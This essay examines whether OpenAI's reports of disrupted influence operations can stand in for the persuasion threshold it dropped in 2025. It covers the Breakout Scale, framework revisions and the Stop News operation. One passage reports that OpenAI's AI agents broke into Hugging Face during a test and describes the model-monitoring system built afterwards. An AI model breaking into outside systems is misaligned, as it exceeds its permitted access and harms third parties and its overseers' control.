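# Reports of disrupted influence operations as a replacement for persuasion capability thresholds

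## What disruption reports and persuasion thresholds are

A persuasion threshold is a stated level of persuasive ability that triggers safeguards or bars release once an AI model reaches it. A disruption report is a company's public account of a deceptive political campaign that it found and acted against, usually by banning accounts. Both address the danger that people will use large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dropped its persuasion threshold and said it would instead address the risk through measures that include detecting and disrupting such campaigns. Whether disruption can replace the threshold depends on what companies can learn from each.

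### Influence operations

The campaigns in question are influence operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Concealment is essential, so a party that runs a misleading advertisement under its own name is not running an influence operation, and neither is a citizen who shares a false story in good faith. An operation can also circulate accurate material to make a fake source look respectable.

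Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) for networks that work together through fake accounts to mislead people. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Nathaniel Gleicher distinguished CIB from plain inauthentic behavior. People engaged in CIB typically hide who is behind a campaign to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Those engaged in plain inauthentic behavior mostly want wider distribution for their content, and often money. For example, they post about American politics to draw readers to pages full of advertisements. The two can look the same at first, so investigators have to work out motive as well as method.

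### How a disruption report comes about

Disruption reports began with social media companies. Meta's list of threat disruptions (2024) starts with a September 2017 update on information operations on Facebook. The company announced removals country by country in 2019, began monthly reports in March 2020, and switched to quarterly ones in 2022. OpenAI began public threat reporting in February 2024 and published *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), with case studies of five operations, that May. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including those of hackers and scammers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A year later, its count of covert influence operations alone was 30, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

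One case, which OpenAI published in August 2026, shows most of the stages. It began when investigators were looking into AI-generated social media posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Such signals are hard for an AI developer to interpret because most of what operators ask for, such as a translation or a website, is innocent in itself and many other people ask for it too. OpenAI calls this the gray zone. Because a single request reveals so little, its investigators look for patterns of behavior across many exchanges. One user in the Burke case asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels about five countries, and then repeatedly for summaries of those channels in Russian.

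Investigators next link accounts into a cluster that appears to serve one operation. The Burke operators wrote their prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian, and used VPNs (software that disguises a user's location) because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Investigators then matched the generated text to posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also looked at the institute's website, where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

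Links of this sort vary in strength, and a shared theme or image proves little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an account in one Chinese cluster that had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier operation. OpenAI judged the overlap too weak to establish that the cluster and the earlier operation were connected.

Investigators then make an attribution, which is a judgment of who is responsible, and state how confident they are in it. OpenAI wrote that the Burke accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but this does not identify the sponsor. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the operators.

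People disagree about how much certainty to require when attributing an operation, because the standard affects which cases the public hears about. In an essay for a Carnegie Endowment collection, Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), three Twitter employees, Patrick Conlon, William Nuland and Kanishk Karan, wrote that the field had borrowed strict attribution standards from cybersecurity and that companies often used them to decide whether to disclose an operation. Operations that flood a topic with spam for a few days leave little of the evidence those standards require, so a company that publishes only what it can attribute with confidence will under-report them. OpenAI's willingness to publish attributions it rates only as "likely" reduces this problem.

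Banning accounts is the simplest step and ends the operators' access through them, but an AI developer cannot take down a post on X or a website that somebody else hosts. It depends on others to do that, which is one reason to share what it knows. After the five cases of May 2024, OpenAI passed threat indicators (identifying traces such as account names or web addresses) to other companies in the industry. In October 2026, it gave information on a Russian and an Iranian case to the relevant authorities.

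Publication usually comes last. OpenAI says it publishes reports to help other companies, governments and the public recognise similar attempts, and at least one report has done so. In 2025, OpenAI used a report from Anthropic, a rival developer, to link an operation Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

A published report also includes an estimate of the operation's impact. The operators' own accounts of this are unreliable, since they have superiors or clients to impress. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operators who took credit in internal memos for events they had not caused. Investigators therefore have to look for public traces of the operation, and OpenAI grades what they find on the Breakout Scale, described below.

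### Persuasion thresholds and gating

Pre-deployment gating means making a model's release depend on the results of tests the developer runs beforehand. A persuasion threshold is one possible gate.

Suppose a developer recruits 3,000 adults and asks each to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they support higher bus fares. A thousand then discuss the fares with the new model, which is instructed to argue for the increase. Another thousand read a leaflet by a professional campaigner, and the last thousand do neither. Everyone then rates the proposal again. Support rises by 1 point among those who did neither, by 5 among the leaflet readers and by 9 among those who talked to the model. The 1 point would have come anyway, so the leaflet raised support by 4 points and the model by 8.

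The developer had announced in advance that it would hold back any model that beat the leaflet by more than 3 points. This model beats it by 4, so the developer must add safeguards, such as a block on mass-produced political messages, and show that they work before releasing it. If the model had beaten the leaflet by only 2 points, the developer would have released it.

One weakness is that the 3-point threshold is a choice, and a different topic or a longer conversation might give a different result. Another is that participants know they are in a study and have agreed to pay attention, unlike most people scrolling through a feed.

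### The Breakout Scale

Investigators want a measure that they can apply quickly and from the outside to operations already under way. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika, proposed one in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 and returned to it in a 2022 essay for the Carnegie collection. The scale has six categories, modelled on the ratings for tropical storms. An investigator asks how many communities have encountered the operation's content and on how many platforms it has appeared. Nimmo defines a community as a group of like-minded people who take their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include social media, newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities.

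| Category | Criterion | Example given by Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a message and that no outsider retweets |
| Two | Several platforms but no spread beyond the starting community, or several communities on a single platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
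| Three | Several platforms, with several communities on each | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places picked up its content |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by Russian trolls |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, as British opposition leader, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
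| Six | A direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

Nimmo reworded the top category, Category Six, between 2020 and 2022. In the 2020 version, an operation qualified if it triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or if it included a call for violence. In the 2022 version, it must have an actual effect or pose a credible risk of one, and intent and apparent ability must be visible in some detail. An unread post urging people to riot would no longer qualify.

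In a hypothetical operation, ten fake residents post on X that their town's new water plant is making children ill. The operation is in Category One while only those ten accounts like or share the posts. It moves to Category Two when the operators copy the posts to Facebook and Telegram, where nobody else reacts either. It reaches Category Three when a parents' group and an anti-tax group on Facebook begin to share the story, as do separate circles of users on X and Telegram. It reaches Category Four when the local newspaper prints "Residents fear new water plant" and quotes two of the fake residents as if they were real. It reaches Category Five when a candidate for mayor repeats the story at a rally, and Category Six when the council suspends work on the plant.

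An operation can skip categories. If the candidate had come across the first Telegram post, the story would have jumped straight from Two to Five. Secondary Infektion made that jump with Corbyn's press conference, and a single Spamouflage video made it when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore recommends rating a long campaign moment by moment, and describes Spamouflage as a steady Two with occasional jumps to Five.

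Investigators also use the rating to decide what to do next. Nimmo suggests keeping a One or Two under observation until attribution is firm. With a Three, it may be better to tell the platforms privately, since public exposure could itself bring the press coverage that makes it a Four. Publishing immediately adds little risk for a Five or Six.

The scale doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind. The operation in the water-plant story reached the top category, but that rating doesn't show how many residents believed the claim or voted differently because of it. The omission is deliberate. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that analysts don't have to measure changes in the targets' behavior, and Nimmo himself speaks of "potential impact". He reasons that content has to reach an audience before it can affect one.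 A low rating is therefore fairly good evidence that an attempt at mass persuasion failed, but an attempt with a high rating may have failed too, since the rating shows only that it had the chance to succeed.

Even the low ratings depend on what investigators can see. In another essay in the collection, João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos considered WhatsApp, where groups then held up to 256 people. If every member of a full group forwards a message to a different full group, about 65,500 people can receive it in one round, through private chats that outsiders can hardly trace.

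Another gap, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, is that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for those that build relationships or work their way into a community. The paper cites Anthropic, which called in April 2025 for new ways to evaluate such cases. For example, an operation that uses fake personas to befriend forty local officials might never rise above Category One.

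Nimmo, who created the scale, now works for one of the companies that use it. He went from Graphika to Meta, where he was global lead of threat intelligence, and joined OpenAI in February 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. In June 2026 he was Principal Investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, according to an OpenAI event page (2026). Because the criteria are public, outsiders can check a rating against the posts and articles that OpenAI identifies, but not whether OpenAI found them all. The company also has an interest in low ratings, which make its product appear to have done little harm.

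### Testing a model, describing its users

In the bus-fare test, the developer examines a model before people use it, and the result applies to all later users, including those the developer would never have noticed. A disruption report describes only the users the developer caught, when the model is already available to everyone else.

Persuasion tests and the Breakout Scale also measure different parts of the harm. The number of people an operation persuades is roughly the number who see its content multiplied by the share of them who change their minds. A persuasion test estimates only that share, and the Breakout Scale estimates only the audience. Some evidence suggests that audience size depends little on the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost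 none, which the company attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This favors disruption reports, because an operator with a very persuasive model but no followers will persuade hardly anyone. The argument is much weaker where persuasion happens in private conversation, which requires no following.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behavior, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. The bus-fare experiment nearly meets that standard because it has a comparison group, but it records opinions rather than behavior. A disruption report is much further from meeting it, since investigators have no comparison group that the operation didn't reach.

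When a model fails its persuasion test, it is delayed for everyone, including honest users, because of harm that may never occur. A ban affects only the operator, who loses an account after already getting some use out of the model.

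## OpenAI's decision to replace its persuasion threshold

On December 18, 2023, OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it labeled a beta. The framework set rules for deciding whether a new model was too dangerous to release or develop further. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework sixteen months later. It addressed persuasion again in another document in 2026 but set no threshold for it.

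### The persuasion levels of 2023

OpenAI distinguished four levels of persuasive ability, defined by the kind of human persuasion a model could make cheap to produce. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes work, such as holding a one-to-one conversation with a voter or producing a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

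| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect | Release allowed |
| Medium | Matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a conversation with a random person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | Release allowed |
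| High | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No release, though development may continue |
| Critical | Can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No release, and no further development except to make the model safer |

The consequences depended on the model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards. The company planned to run the same tests with and without safeguards, so a model with "high" raw ability could still be released if the safeguards lowered its score to "medium". One safeguard OpenAI had in mind was restricting access to trusted parties. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company reviewed the results, and the leadership made decisions that the board could overrule.

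These levels are much vaguer than the 3-point limit in the bus-fare example. A tester can compare a model with an op-ed or a chat with a stranger, but nobody can recruit a "country-wide change agent" for a comparison group, and OpenAI did not explain how many minds such a person changes. It called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. A tester could probably have told when a model reached medium, but it would have been far harder to recognize high, the level that blocked a release.

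*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI published findings under the framework for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. OpenAI released all six, so by its own rule each must have scored medium or lower on persuasion with safeguards in place. The list therefore gives no example of the persuasion threshold preventing a release.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted after the 2025 revision, OpenAI also ignored its commitments to test versions of each model that it had trained further for the misuse in question and to have independent third parties audit the results. The critique also objects to scoring a model with its safeguards on, because a model that refuses a plain request will often comply once a user finds a way around the refusal (a jailbreak). A reassuring persuasion score might therefore have shown only that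 the model refused direct requests, so the threshold OpenAI gave up was weaker in practice than on paper.

The framework included monitoring from the start. OpenAI planned to use the misuse it observed to update its ratings and design better tests, and it published its May 2024 report on five influence operations while the persuasion threshold was in force. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model rated medium for persuasion without further persuasion safeguards, so investigators already had to deal with any covert campaign that used one.

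### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. It has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests every major model in these areas and prepares safeguards in advance. To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they fail.

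Persuasion most likely failed the criterion of severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A stolen election would qualify only through its consequences, such as a war, so the definition leaves out the harm that had justified the high level in 2023. The sentence that excludes persuasion supports this reading, since it refers to OpenAI's "specific definition of severe harms", as does the company's treatment of other risks. The revision created research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria, for instance because nobody can measure them rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there but not persuasion, which would have belonged there if measurement had been the only difficulty.

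Even so, the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a shift in volunteers' opinions is only indirect evidence that a model could change an election result.

Persuasion has a reasonable claim to be net new, even though influence operations are much older than chatbots. OpenAI asks whether the same kind of actor could have achieved the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost. Low cost was the whole reason for tracking persuasion in 2023. If three people can now produce what used to take a staff of three hundred, that is new by OpenAI's definition. Persuasion probably also counts as plausible, because one can describe a causal path from it to mass death, for example through incitement to ethnic violence.

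The remaining criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, matters most for the choice between a threshold and disruption. OpenAI means harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly repair. Most influence operations need weeks or months to build an audience, and in that time a developer can ban the accounts, a platform can delete the posts and a newspaper can expose the fraud. If the damage grows slowly and others can undo it, a company can wait and watch. This reasoning applies poorly to elections, because voters who learn in December that a fake news site misled them in November cannot recast their votes.

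The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to release a model that reaches the High level in a tracked category if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Keeping persuasion as a tracked category would therefore not necessarily have prevented the release of a very persuasive model. Because OpenAI removed the category, it no longer has to test each model for persuasion, report the result and make a documented case that the safeguards work.

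Monitoring can be one of those safeguards. For the tracked categories, OpenAI accepts the argument that "usage monitoring" by people and automated systems will catch malicious users within an acceptable time and before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The company must choose a measure of how well the monitoring works and set the level required. OpenAI relies heavily on the same kind of monitoring for persuasion but does not have to make that argument.

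### The three measures in its place

OpenAI named three measures that would deal with persuasion from then on. One is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, together with safeguards that back up its ban on manipulating political views. This measure works on individual requests. It can stop a user who openly asks for a hundred fake voters, but it has little effect on the innocent-looking requests of the gray zone.

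OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Campaigns and lobbying firms that work under their own names have some reason to comply, because they have reputations to protect. The Burke operators were already evading one of OpenAI's bans, so this restriction was unlikely to deter them.

The remaining measure is investigating misuse, which includes detecting and disrupting influence operations. It is the only one of the three designed to find people who conceal what they are doing, so addressing covert campaigns depends mostly on it.

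OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which works on ways to record where media came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. It promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are but did not commit to acting at any particular level of persuasiveness.

### The dispute over the removal

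The day after the revision, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to it in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for Fortune. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that the risk is less clearly defined than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Terms of service seemed to him an adequate way to handle it.

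Persuasive ability also has good uses, which makes it awkward to restrict with a threshold. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that is good at this will score well on a persuasion test, so a threshold would delay it as well as a model that is good at spreading conspiracy theories.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* strongly criticizes OpenAI's general reliability but, in a footnote, accepts the removal of the persuasion category. The footnote expresses some worry about manipulation and deception but little about models that change people's views, which had been the category's main focus. Elsewhere, the critique gives a reason for patience with misuse of biological and cyber capabilities, which is that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and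 small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse is. This reasoning applies to influence operations only if small ones can be detected, and those conducted through private conversation may not be.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was trying to increase revenue. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, objected that persuasion can be very dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Both approaches can miss such harm. A test that averages over thousands of adults can hide an effect on a vulnerable few, and a disruption report covers organized campaigns, so it provides little information about a lonely teenager's conversations with a chatbot. Shyam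 Krishna of RAND Europe took no side and noted that the persuasive power of AI in politics was still disputed.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, feared a trend in which companies downgrade a risk just as their systems begin to approach it. She also complained that developers avoid publishing safety evaluations by deciding that a model is not at the "frontier". OpenAI had done so that week with GPT-4.1, which it released without a safety report. Her second complaint also weakens the case for thresholds, because a voluntary test offers little protection when the developer can exempt a model from it.

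Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes long commentaries on AI policy, disputed the assumption that harm from persuasion can be remedied. The only technical ground he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agreed that this requirement made sense, since there is less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he argued that persuasion could be impossible to stop once under way, because the people who would have to stop it would have been persuaded not to. He thought this could begin well below the critical level OpenAI set in 2023, and that at that level no response from society at large could be expected to cope.

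The objection is strong for a model of that kind but applies much less to the operations investigators had exposed by then, such as Secondary Infektion, which did not persuade anyone to leave it alone. The dispute therefore depends partly on how persuasive the models are, which the 2023 framework at least required OpenAI to keep checking. OpenAI expects persuasion to remain a manageable problem, but under the revision it no longer has to publish the measurement that would show when that had changed.

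### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI described its existing Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document lists four systemic risks: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the EU code's name for the category that includes persuasion misuse, and OpenAI's description of it explicitly covers influence operations, election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes.

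Cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control each have three tiers that describe what a model can do. In the second cyber tier, for example, a model removes obstacles that keep small organizations from attacking on a large scale. Harmful manipulation, covered in the same part of the document, has one paragraph and no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for this one. It says monitoring after release is the better tool for many manipulation risks, including influence operations.

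OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which it judges partly by reviewing the tiers for each category. The rule formally covers manipulation, but manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI has not defined what level of it would be unacceptable. The company could still hold back a model based on a general judgment of the evidence, but outsiders would have no way of knowing when it should.

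OpenAI's justification also changed. In 2025 it excluded persuasion because the risk did not meet its criteria, most likely the one for severity. In 2026 it listed manipulation among the systemic risks but argued that testing before release is the wrong way to address it. The two positions are compatible because the 2026 document follows legal definitions and sets a far lower threshold for harm, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The newer argument is a claim about what works, so the record of disrupted operations can be evidence for or against it. The manipulation section offers no such evidence, and it gives no detection rate or target for how quickly OpenAI should act.

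OpenAI has shown that it can set such a target. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a new system for monitoring its most capable models during training and testing. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI built it up after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new system monitors models rather than customers, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI finds influence operations. The earlier failure is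 still relevant because OpenAI chose what to monitor based on its estimate of the model's capabilities, and that estimate was wrong.

In the same August announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because of concerns about cybersecurity and the control of its own models, but not persuasion. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with its newest models on November 17, assesses the same three tracked categories and gives no persuasion rating. According to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and only Astra is High for self-improvement.

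OpenAI released both models anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. If persuasion had remained a tracked category, a high score would probably also have led to a release with extra safeguards. An outright ban on persuasive models was never very likely, so the realistic alternative to relying on disruption is a test that requires the company to strengthen its defenses and show that they work.

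### Four conditions for the substitution

OpenAI has not said under what conditions its investigations could replace a persuasion threshold. The closest it has come is its standard for usage monitoring in the tracked categories, which requires it to catch malicious users in time and before the harm grows too large. The four conditions below adapt this standard to influence operations and are not OpenAI's own.

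1. The developer sees the operations that matter.
2. It acts in time.
3. It stops an operation by banning it.
4. The operations it misses do limited harm.

Disruption does not have to meet these conditions perfectly, since the threshold it replaced was vague and OpenAI applied it loosely. The conditions are also more demanding for some models than for others. The 2023 framework allowed the release of models rated medium and relied on monitoring for the remaining risk, so removing the threshold matters only for a model that would have been rated high. Evidence from operations that used weaker models may not apply to such a model.

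A developer can detect many influence operations and still miss the ones that matter, for example by catching thirty clumsy networks but overlooking one with a national audience. It can also see only what happens on its own service. If operators download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer that released it has no prompts to examine.

A developer acts in time if it bans the accounts before the content has had its effect. The time available depends on the target. Investigators may have months to stop a slow effort to improve a government's image abroad, but they have almost no time to stop a forged document released two days before a vote. The developer can publish later without much loss, as long as the platforms carrying the content hear about the operation early.

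A ban stops an operation only if the operators can't easily carry on without the account. They may open another one, switch to a rival's model or go back to writing by hand. Investigators call it displacement when operators move to another account, model or tool, and it can make a successful ban look more useful than it was. A ban that delays the operators by several weeks just before an election may still be enough.

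The harm done by missed operations is the hardest of the four to establish because disruption reports leave those operations out. Outside researchers can look for them and rate their spread on the Breakout Scale, but the harm also depends on how persuasive the model is. OpenAI can't be confident that the operations it misses are harmless without an estimate of the model's persuasive ability, which it stopped rating in April 2025.

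## Stop News and the first OpenAI reports

When OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025, it had been publishing accounts of influence operations for less than a year. Most of those operations had reached almost nobody. These cases were the evidence available at the time for judging whether disrupting operations could replace the threshold. OpenAI's rating of one of them, a Russian operation called Stop News, later proved too high, and the operators came back after OpenAI banned them.

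### Five operations in May 2024

*AI and Covert Influence Operations*, published in May 2024, covers three months of bans. OpenAI put one of the five operations in Category One of the Breakout Scale. It put the other four in Category Two because they were active on several platforms but never spread to outsiders.

| Operation | Who ran it | What the operators used the models for | Audience OpenAI found | Category |
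|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | People in Russia | Fixing code that posted automatically on Telegram; short political comments in Russian and English | Very few comments drew a like or a reply | One |
| Doppelganger | A long-running Russian operation | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; Facebook posts | On the meme site 9GAG, 5 to 10 upvotes per post, mainly from its own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes | Two |
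| Spamouflage | A Chinese network that Meta links to law enforcement | Comments and articles; research on social media; fixing code | No large following; some posts had no visible views except those of OpenAI's investigators | Two |
| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | An Iranian entity | Articles, headlines and website tags | 10 followers on TikTok and 350 on two Russian networks | Two |
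| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm | Articles, comments and invented personas | Little engagement except from its own accounts | Two |

The models did save the operators work. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that all five operations produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. None relied on AI for everything. Spamouflage accounts mixed generated comments with others in clumsy English that people had apparently written, and Doppelganger posted generated comments alongside memes that were years old.

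OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully enlarged the audience of any of the five operations. The lack of a comparison group matters less here than it would for a popular operation, because a model can't have added more readers than the operation had in total. Even if AI brought in all ten of IUVM's TikTok followers, the increase in reach would be trivial.

The argument depends on a full count of the audience, though, which OpenAI lacked for two of the operations. It rated only the part of Doppelganger that used its models. For Zero Zeno, it had no engagement figures for the many accounts that Meta and X had already disabled. Meta's numbers fill some of that gap. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that about 2,000 accounts had followed the firm's Instagram accounts, about 500 had followed its Facebook Pages, and fewer than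 100 had joined its Facebook group. The missing audience was therefore probably small too.

In May 2024, Zero Zeno began posting about the Indian election, criticizing the ruling BJP and praising the opposition Congress party, and OpenAI disrupted the activity in less than 24 hours. But outside researchers had already described the network in February and March, so the quick response is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a previously unknown operation as quickly.

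Reach is also a poor measure of some of the operators' activities. The Spamouflage network used OpenAI's models to fix code for a website that published personal information about government critics in the Chinese diaspora and called them traitors. Such a site can frighten the people it names even if nobody else reads it.

OpenAI warned in the same report that operations like these could still rate higher on the scale, especially if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified them. In February 2025, two months before it dropped the threshold, OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets, the first time it had seen a Chinese actor do so. Some operations have since received higher ratings, so the May 2024 results describe how operators fared with the models of that time.

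### Stop News in October 2024

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, includes four networks that had posted about elections, all in Category Two. Stop News ranked higher, in Category Three.

The investigation started from clues that Meta had published. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024) described a Russian network of fake news sites aimed at English and French speakers. One site posed as a British outlet and listed the address of *OK!* magazine and the tax number of an unrelated marketing firm as its own. Meta removed 20 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and nine Instagram accounts, which together had about 2,100 followers. It had no control over the websites, which kept publishing.

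OpenAI found and banned ChatGPT accounts that were writing for the network. Much of their output was harmless. The English articles mostly covered British news, sport and culture. One of the sites seemed to carry nothing political, while another mixed these stories with criticism of Ukraine. Many of the French pieces were about African music, and some attacked France over its running of the Paris Olympics. The same accounts also wrote advertising for businesses around St. Petersburg, including the welcome page of a renovation company. OpenAI therefore thought that a marketing firm was running the operation alongside its ordinary work.

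On social media, Stop News did no better than the May operations. Most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and the many cartoon-style images it generated drew few or no likes. It received the higher rating because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California had notices on their websites announcing an "information partnership" with one of the fake British outlets. The notices typically said that the outlet would publicize the organization and could in return engage with its members.

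OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) treats these notices as some evidence that real people in different settings engaged with the operation. OpenAI said it did not know how the partnerships began or whether the partners had heard from the outlets again. Even genuine partnerships would have been weak evidence for a Category Three rating, which on Nimmo's definition requires several communities on each of several platforms.

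### The revised rating

In June 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference, published a joint report with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). VIGINUM concluded that a web marketing company had probably run the fake outlets as a subcontractor of African Initiative, a Russian news agency, according to AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. VIGINUM and other researchers also found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organizations' websites to post the notices without the administrators' knowledge.

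The operators were active again by then, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), published in October, gives new figures and a new rating.

| | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fewer than 100 followers for most accounts | 172 followers for the main Africa account; at most four retweets of any post |
| Other social media | About 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram before Meta's removals | About 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok; about 255,000 views of 50 YouTube videos |
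| Outside organizations | Apparent partnerships in Britain and California | Partnerships probably fictional |
| Breakout Scale | Category Three | Category Two |

Stop News used its own websites, X, YouTube and TikTok, which rules out Category One. It could rise above Category Two only if its content spread between communities. That did not happen on X, where its most successful post had four retweets.

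The 255,000 YouTube views average about 5,100 per video, which is respectable for a small channel. On TikTok, 56 videos received 5,855 likes, or about 105 each. OpenAI looked for signs that viewers had shared the videos or that news media had cited them, and found none. Without the partnerships, OpenAI had no other evidence to support a Three, so it lowered the operation to a Two.

Stop News's rating fell from Category Three in 2024 to Category Two a year later, although its visible audience had grown from a few thousand followers at most to a quarter of a million views on one channel. The scale gives little weight to people who watch a video and do nothing more. It is unclear how many such people there were. One person can watch many times, software can produce views, and AFP reported that VIGINUM had caught the operation using "malign techniques" to boost its numbers. But if only one view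 in ten came from a new person, more than 25,000 people saw the videos, and the Category Two rating does not reflect that.

In 2024, Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Dark Reading that text-based campaigns were largely ineffective because people read less and less, and that images and video were what scared him. Stop News used text, images and video. Its generated cartoons didn't help it, but its videos drew far more viewers than its X account had followers. This is only limited evidence for Williams's concern, since it comes from one operation with a synthetic newsreader.

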